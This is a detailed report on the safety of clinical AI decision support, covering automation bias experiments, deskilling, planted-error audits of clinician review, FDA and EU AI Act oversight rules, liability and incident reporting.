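Deciding which work to stop may mean choosing between patients, and it is easier to make that choice fairly in advance. Straw and colleagues describe a cancer service that had to ration chemotherapy during a cyberattack and gave priority to patients with worsening pain or organs at immediate risk. They also report that in one attack, if staff did not record a patient's allergy on admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. A hospital that loses its prescribing alerts for a day should therefore check that day's prescriptions against the alerts once they are restored, starting with patients who are still taking the drugs.

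A few successful test cases do not show that the tool is ready to return. Before the Swedish update, clinical staff had suggested testing the new version at full scale. The organisation rejected the idea for lack of resources, and the system then failed under the load of normal use. An AI tool that returns after an outage may face a heavier load, because it must process the backlog as well as that day's patients.

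## Which countermeasures help clinicians catch errors and take over

A downtime plan helps only once staff know that a tool has stopped working, so hospitals also need ways to help clinicians notice silent failures and stay able to work unaided. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch errors, nearly all in simulations, but have done much less work on preserving clinicians' skills.

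### Training in which the tool fails

People who have seen a tool fail may check it more afterwards, so deliberate failures during training might counter complacency. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students and a simulated life-support system like the one in Manzey's later takeover experiments. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

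In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced a failure. The groups were small (roughly eight of 10 students against two of 11), but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing a single miss had taught the first group about as much as training had taught the second. In a hospital, that first miss could harm a patient, which is a good reason to have clinicians experience one in a simulator.

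The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey's team had found the reverse pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. A hospital that trains nurses on a sepsis score's false alarms should therefore not expect them to get better at noticing the patients the score misses.

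The proportion of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis also varied widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues give a range of 21% to 75% for two studies with similar tasks. Small differences in set-up evidently have a large effect, so a hospital cannot use either figure as an estimate for its own staff.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave all the students a wrong one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail earlier accepted it (5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20%). The early failure also lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As their trust returned, they kept opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% in the group without the early failure.

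No clinicians took part, and the longest sessions lasted two hours, so this work doesn't show whether the effect would last a month on a ward. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice for clinicians who treat sepsis. The main burden would be staff time, since Bahner's results imply that the training needs a separate exercise for each way the tool can fail, and hospitals might have to repeat it.

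### Warnings and general education

Warnings cost far less than simulations, but they have a weaker record. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave wrong instructions six other times. The students knew the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

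Students who were taught that they could verify the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those who were taught that they must verify them averaged 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, which was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, made fewer, averaging 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either type of error, and neither did adding a second crew member, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve.

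*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, but that may not be enough. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while people working without an aid missed 0.18. These participants underrated the aid, so a more accurate figure would have given them less reason to check.

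General education about AI has not solved the problem either, as flawed advice still misled the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their training on LLMs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments with deliberate failures, which may seem to contradict this conclusion, are compatible with it if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students who had already seen the aid fail still accepted its next wrong diagnosis.

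### Signals that a particular answer may be wrong

A reminder that appears with every recommendation doesn't help a doctor identify which ones to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which they posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The comparison group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families.

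Physicians who saw both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the most direct evidence that a change to the screen can help physicians who are using an LLM. Because the physicians saw the two signals together, their separate effects are unknown, though Skitka's results suggest that the traffic light is the more likely cause. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the signals had far more opportunity to help than they would have with an accurate tool.

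The signal depends on other LLMs disagreeing with a wrong answer. They may do this readily when a researcher has planted the error, but less often when the error is one that LLMs tend to share. A green light on a wrong answer could then do harm by reassuring physicians. Suppose physicians catch 40 of a tool's 100 errors without the signal. With it, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If the light is red for 80 of the errors, they catch 60. If it is red for only 30, they catch 35, fewer than the 40 they catch without the signal. A hospital would need to know how often the light is red when its own tool is wrong, and how often it is red when the tool is right, since every false warning takes time to check.

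### Withholding uncertain output

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have often estimated its benefits by assuming that clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would have without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs, and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was contributing. Each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any prediction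 the software withheld.

| Decisions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the additional unnecessary treatments but none of the additional missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. They suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have come to mind more easily than the hidden ones.

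Compared with working alone, false negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice, and by only 2 points among those who had. Familiarity may therefore help, although the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so fatigue could explain part of the increase.

The test was easier than real use because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the software withheld every wrong prediction. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong and will let some through. It will also withhold more correct ones than the 11% in this study, and clinicians will lose that useful advice. A department that adopts the method could label each hidden condition "not assessed" and require an explicit decision on it, but it would have to test whether that wording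 works better.

### Explanations

An explanation might expose a mistake, for example by citing a finding that is not on the scan, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without an LLM or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

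| Format of the advice | LLM's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | Radiologists who gave the LLM's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 80.0% |
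| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points higher | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the LLM is right, but the last column only partly supports this. Radiologists resisted wrong advice much better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but no better than with almost no explanation. When the LLM's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, 94% of answers still matched the LLM's diagnosis, so the radiologists do not seem to have relied heavily on the reasoning.

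Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group had no clear advantage, but an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The figures for wrong advice come from only a few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and on seven with the list, so the two groups of radiologists did not face the same set of errors.

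Spitzer and colleagues suggest that when a tool offers five possible diagnoses, the list may look complete, so doctors don't look for a sixth. Designers therefore have reason to be careful with such lists, even though they would seem to encourage doctors' routine practice of considering several diagnoses.

Explanations from image-reading software also have a mixed record. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance* cites a randomized study in which explanations did not fully offset the harm from a biased model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software, tended to make users less sure of their diagnosis. AI feedback helped overall, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,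 a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A hospital therefore has little reason to treat an explanation as a safeguard until it has tested how clinicians respond to that format when the software is wrong.

### Whether to consult the AI first or second

Clinicians who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should reduce automation bias, and it should also help clinicians take over, because they already know the case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first. The 70 US physicians in the trial had an hour for up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's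 and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 gave their own answers first and could then revise them.

Physicians averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Those using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16). Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones did little.

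This is evidence against a rule that clinicians should always judge a case before consulting the AI. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Physicians do well by following an AI that good, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps them resist a bad answer. A trial that varied the order and, like Qazi's, planted errors could answer that question. Even this AI did not always help. Among Everett's physicians who answered first, consulting it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

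Having clinicians make a first judgment before they see the AI's answer also seems to offer limited protection. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents changed their mammogram assessments after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI output showed something they had overlooked, and about as often they simply trusted it over their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

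Another drawback of asking the AI second is that it may repeat the physician's diagnoses. In Everett's trial, when the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A physician could mistake this repetition for confirmation. Hospitals can avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer and hiding the result until the clinician has finished.

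Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but the difference was not significant. Answering first also records what the clinician would have decided alone, which a hospital could use to track unaided performance over time and to count how often clinicians abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice.

### Keeping unaided skills

To guard against deskilling, a hospital could schedule some work without AI, have clinicians practise in a simulator, or rotate the tool so that nobody uses it every day. No clinical trial appears to have tested whether any of these preserves skill. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies come closest to testing rotation, since the endoscopists used AI for only some patients. But neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so they cannot show whether the unaided work helped.

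Recommendations go beyond the current evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, to preserve their unaided scanning skills, though it acknowledges that no study has directly shown that AI erodes them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in several countries about the risk and possible remedies. Such a survey can show which remedies specialists would accept, but not which ones work.

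Some evidence supports simulation as a way to learn a skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot, and one group had AI guidance that displayed an expert's movements. That group also did better in three test sessions without the guidance. This is encouraging evidence on never-skilling, but it does not show how much practice an experienced surgeon needs to keep a skill. If clinicians resemble the pilots Casner studied, they should spend more of that practice on diagnosis and keeping track of a case than on handling instruments.

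Unaided work can also harm patients. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial, a screening service that returned to double reading without AI for a tenth of its women would find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened. It could avoid most of that loss by having a radiologist record a decision without AI and then running the AI before sending the result, but the radiologist might search less carefully knowing that the AI will follow. An endoscopist cannot easily repeat a colonoscopy with the AI on, so a department might have to use recorded videos, which test the ability to spot polyps but not to bring them into view.

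### How a department could measure its own fallback

A department can measure how well its staff catch errors by planting errors in the work they review. For example, if doctors review discharge summaries drafted by an LLM, the department could take drafts for old cases, put errors into some of them and mix them all with the doctors' ordinary work. The staff would know the programme exists but not which cases belong to it, and the software would block those summaries from reaching a patient or a family doctor.

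| Test | What the department does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted omission | Removes an important drug from a correct draft | How often the reviewer restores it |
| Planted false statement | Changes a dose or adds a diagnosis | How often the reviewer corrects it |
| Intact draft | Changes nothing | How often the reviewer alters something correct |
| Unaided case | Supplies the record without a draft | How often the doctor gets the same facts right alone, and how long it takes |
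| Simulated takeover | Lets a wrong output mislead a team about a patient in a simulator | The time until the team notices, and then until it starts the right treatment |
| Outage drill | Switches the tool off for a session with extra staff on hand | How many patients the usual staff could have handled |

Results for omissions and false statements should be reported separately, because the students in Bahner's study improved on one kind of error but not the other. Cases that doctors handle without the AI show how many errors they would have made anyway, which Dratsch's experiment could not show. These cases should use the same records as the cases with planted errors but go to different doctors, so that nobody sees a case twice.

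Writing test cases takes clinicians' time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, argues that LLMs make such tests practical by producing realistic cases for experts to review. Its cases described the scans in words. Written cases would suit a test of discharge summaries, but testing whether radiologists can see an unmarked cancer requires real images.

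A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so a department could not tell whether its reviewers miss a fifth of errors or three-fifths.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
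| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Even a perfect 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 84%. The department would need about 80 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. Ten doctors who each met two a month would reach that number in four months. If each reviewed 200 drafts a month, planted errors would make up 1% of their work.

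These intervals also assume that the results are independent. If two doctors reviewed all 20 drafts, one who never opens the record could determine the result, so the department should spread the errors across many doctors. It should not judge individual doctors on a handful of cases.

Planting more errors would give a faster but less realistic answer. The students in Manzey's study checked more after a single failure, and doctors who keep finding planted errors may do the same. The measured catch rate would then be higher than in a department without the programme. That is a drawback for research, but the department may welcome it because the test would also train its staff. The department would probably have to keep planting errors to maintain the benefit.

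## Whether clinician review makes decision support safe

The case for using an imperfect tool is often that a clinician will correct its mistakes before they harm a patient, so a department needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

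The argument that clinician review makes decision support safe assumes that the reviewer looks at the case, has evidence that did not come from the tool, has enough time, has the skill to recognise the error, and is free to overrule the tool. If each of these five assumptions holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold, all five hold in only 59% of cases.

### The five premises

A hospital can require a clinician to review every output, but the clinician may only glance at it. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned how much protection such review gives when AI helps interpret X-rays. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that a hospital has to specify what the reviewer should check and audit whether the check works. The experiments on complacency give good reason to doubt that people keep checking a reliable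 tool's output carefully.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, reply that such experiments often make people accept or reject advice outright. On a ward, a doctor might follow part of a recommendation, or order a test because of a wrong diagnosis and find the right one. This is a reasonable defence of clinician review when the tool gives wrong advice, but it helps less when the tool misses something, because a missing alert doesn't prompt anyone to order a test.

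Clinicians often have less independent evidence for checking an AI's output than it seems. For example, an AI-written handover note can repeat an error in a deterioration score. One counterargument is that clinicians can usually still examine the patient or the original image, and software can link each statement in a summary to its source. However, these links only help clinicians check what the summary includes.

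Careful review also takes time. In an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm, 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Clinicians can sensibly respond by concentrating on the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm, but the hospital then cannot claim that someone has reviewed the rest.

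The assumption that clinicians are skilled enough to catch the tool's errors is hardest to defend when the tool is better than they are, which is why Bainbridge thought the human monitor had an impossible task. AHRQ adds that a doctor who relies on an AI scribe may recall less about the patient. But a reviewer can catch errors without being more accurate than the tool if the two make mistakes on different cases.

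Finally, a clinician who recognises an error may hesitate to act on it. Only 38% of the nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI, and 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. About half said that managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. The survey was small and covered many kinds of AI, including staffing software, so its results can't be used to estimate how often nurses defer to a wrong sepsis score. Hospitals can also address this hesitation, for example by deciding in advance who may override a tool, who may suspend it across a unit and who may put it back into use. But more freedom to overrule a tool carries a risk, because clinicians sometimes overrule one that is right.

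### How many errors review removes

Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancers that are visible on their mammograms. A tool marks 900 of the cancers, and a radiologist working alone finds 800. If the radiologist uses the tool and accepts every correct mark, they can miss only cancers among the 100 that the tool left unmarked.

Suppose a tool misses 100 cancers, and the radiologist reviewing the scans normally detects 80% of cancers. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the tool's, the radiologist finds 80 of the 100 and misses 20. But a faint cancer may be hard for both to detect, and automation bias may lead the radiologist to dismiss an unmarked spot as harmless. If the radiologist finds only 30% of the cancers the tool missed, 70 remain undetected.

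| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 200 |
| Tool alone | 100 |
| Both, with independent errors | 20 |
| Both, if the radiologist finds 30% of the unmarked cancers | 70 |

If the tool misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist misses 20%, a hospital that multiplied the two rates would claim that together they miss 2%, when they may miss 7%. Out of 1,000 cancers, that would be 70 missed, still far fewer than the 200 the radiologist would miss alone. Weak review can therefore make the claimed error rate too low, but this doesn't show that the tool does harm.

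The tool harmed some of those 70 women only if the radiologist would have found their cancers without it. If the radiologist would have found only 30 of the 100 unmarked cancers without the tool, the missing marks made no difference. If the radiologist would have found 60, then 30 women went undiagnosed because the radiologist relied on the tool, although 160 others were diagnosed because of it. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did not answer this question either.

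The result also depends on the assumption about correct marks. If the radiologist rejected more than about 14% of them, the number of missed cancers would rise from 70 to more than 200, and the radiologist would do better without the tool. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which a good reviewer can reduce. A department could use planted-error testing to replace the assumed 30% with its own figure.

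### What US and EU rules ask of the reviewer

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a tool helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. A 2016 law excludes decision support from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
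3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Computer-aided detection fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however easily a radiologist can check its marks.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA gives non-binding advice on meeting the fourth criterion. It recommends that developers state in plain language which patients and professionals the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software warn the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

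The FDA argues that automation bias grows in urgent situations because clinicians lack time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking and blood tests, but would oversee the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports this reasoning, since time pressure made experts rely more on the AI but did not make them abandon correct judgments more often.

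The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. A larger weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. The FDA says developers may need to test this with users in some cases, but it does not ask them to measure how many errors clinicians catch. It also lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify. An LLM might meet the criterion by showing a source for each of the six drugs in a discharge summary, but those sources would not help the doctor notice that warfarin was missing.

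The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

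These articles address skill and the freedom to overrule more directly than the FDA's criterion does. Neither explicitly mentions time, although "support" could include it. The part about automation bias may achieve little if providers comply by issuing a warning, since the warnings in Skitka's study reduced commission errors only modestly and did not reduce omission errors.

Article 14 does not yet apply to any clinical tool. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, and the new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

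| Type of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older tool to which Article 14 never applies. The same regulation also weakened a staff training duty, so that organisations have to take measures to help staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

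The rules for medical devices may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws that brings medical devices under the Act.

### Who is responsible for a missed error

If a doctor signs a discharge summary that omits the warfarin and the patient has a stroke, the signature makes the doctor an obvious person to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when automated systems fail, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the people who designed or managed it.

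Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the control room's design and from managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

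Contracts can also leave hospitals and clinicians responsible. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said that makers of electronic records typically have contracts that protect them from liability, which leaves it with hospitals and clinicians. He sees something similar happening with AI. Wells and Park report in *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026) that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

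There is also a good case for holding clinicians to their professional duty. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association argues that doctors' tasks will change but that they remain responsible for clinical judgment and for using technology well. Patients cannot inspect the software, and they need someone who will answer for their care. Doctors already answer for decisions they base on imperfect blood tests and scans. If using AI excused them, they would have less reason to check it.

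The two positions conflict less if responsibility depends on what the clinician could realistically have done. Suppose a hospital gives one doctor two minutes to approve each discharge summary, but the doctor would have to open several documents to discover that warfarin is missing from one. Most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set that pace and perhaps to the company that promised it was safe. A second doctor has 20 minutes and knows that the software often omits drugs, but signs without opening the record. That doctor has failed the patient, whatever the software's faults. Courts may divide responsibility differently, and Axios describes liability for AI errors as largely unresolved.

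### The case for letting AI act alone

If clinicians often fail to correct a tool's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right, one option is to remove them from the task. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, whether or not they use AI, at gathering information from patients, suggesting possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

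The breast cancer example shows how a reviewer could make detection worse. Suppose the radiologist finds 30 of the 100 cancers that the tool missed but rejects 5% of its 900 correct marks, losing 45. Together they miss 115 cancers, compared with 100 for the tool alone. Here, the radiologist lowers detection if they reject more than one in 30 correct marks, though they may still reduce false alarms.

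Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence in an essay by Emanuel and colleagues. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this partly to people's distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and partly to deskilling, though the colonoscopy evidence for deskilling is weaker than they suggest.

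They also cite direct comparisons. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In another study, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomized trial, real patients with diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

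This is strong evidence that AI can outperform doctors at some tasks, and much of it predates the reasoning models that now do better. Most of the comparisons used simulated cases, though, so it is weaker evidence about what happens to patients. Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better performance on a task does not always improve patients' health. In a Kenyan trial he cites, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. But those clinicians were working with AI, so the trial does not show how AI would have done alone. Two of the four people who wrote the essay also have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

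A narrower proposal is to let AI handle the easy cases and send the hard ones to doctors, but sorting them is itself a diagnosis. Suppose 10,000 people report back pain, and 100 of them have a dangerous cause, such as a spinal infection. To classify a patient's pain as routine, the software has to rule out such causes. If it sends 95 of the 100 to a doctor, the other five stay with the AI because their cases look routine, and no clinician is there to notice the mistake.

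In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) also object that AI is least reliable with rare and atypical patients, and that automating routine work leaves clinicians with only the hardest cases while their expertise fades. They suggest a second algorithm that flags patients who differ from those in the training data. Such flags could help with an unusual patient, but not with one whose dangerous illness looks ordinary.

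The objection does not rule out automation, because researchers can test the sorting and the treatment together and compare the results with those of ordinary care. The MASAI trial tested a cautious form of sorting, using AI to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read. But in its earlier analysis, about 15% of the cancers found with AI were in mammograms that scored below 10. A service that let AI clear all of those mammograms without a radiologist would have missed these cancers.

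AI that acts alone at least has to be safe enough without credit for errors that a reviewer might catch. Institutions are not ready for AI to act alone. Regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In August 2026, Axios reported that the FDA had published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices similarly to how physicians are evaluated.

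### What incident reports can reveal

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports of faulty medical equipment since 1972. In 2026 ECRI extended it to errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report confidentially. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about wider dangers. By November it had begun to receive reports about AI.

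A network that collects error reports from many hospitals can find patterns that a single hospital would miss. If an AI scribe adds an invented physical examination to the notes of a telephone call, the doctor who notices may delete the sentence and move on. Similar reports from 10 hospitals would suggest a fault in the product. Reports can also describe how an error happened, which an accuracy figure cannot show.

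However, someone has to notice an error before reporting it. In the example with 1,000 cancers, the radiologist catches 30 of the tool's 100 misses. Suppose the radiologist reports 10 of those 30. Some of the other 70 cancers come to light when the women develop symptoms, and staff trace two of them back to the tool and report them. The network then has 12 reports, 10 of which describe errors the radiologist caught. Anyone who relied on the reports would think that review catches 83% of the tool's misses, when it catches 30%.

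A fall in reports is equally hard to interpret, because the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking it. Calculating an error rate from reports also requires the number of patients the tool assessed.

People may also notice that something has gone wrong without connecting it to AI, which is why Ratwani calls MedStar's own system for reporting AI problems "a weak solution". In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly hospital safety and quality leaders, 31% said they had encountered AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often AI makes mistakes.

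Fear of blame reduces reporting further. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) lists a culture of blame among the year's main threats to patient safety because it discourages staff from reporting problems. A third of the nurses in the Black Book survey said they had become less willing to report a near miss. Hospitals may learn about fewer errors if they hold the reviewer responsible for every one that gets through.

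Hospitals can improve the reports they receive. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a way for staff to flag AI's involvement in a safety incident, and includes clinicians who understand AI in the investigation. Hospitals have to search for errors that nobody noticed, for example by checking a random sample of cases in which the tool raised no alert or by tracing later diagnoses back to earlier scans. MedStar is developing regular tests of its AI tools. The FDA has also given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to track how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Schabacker announced the contract in November without giving a timetable or naming any participating hospitals.
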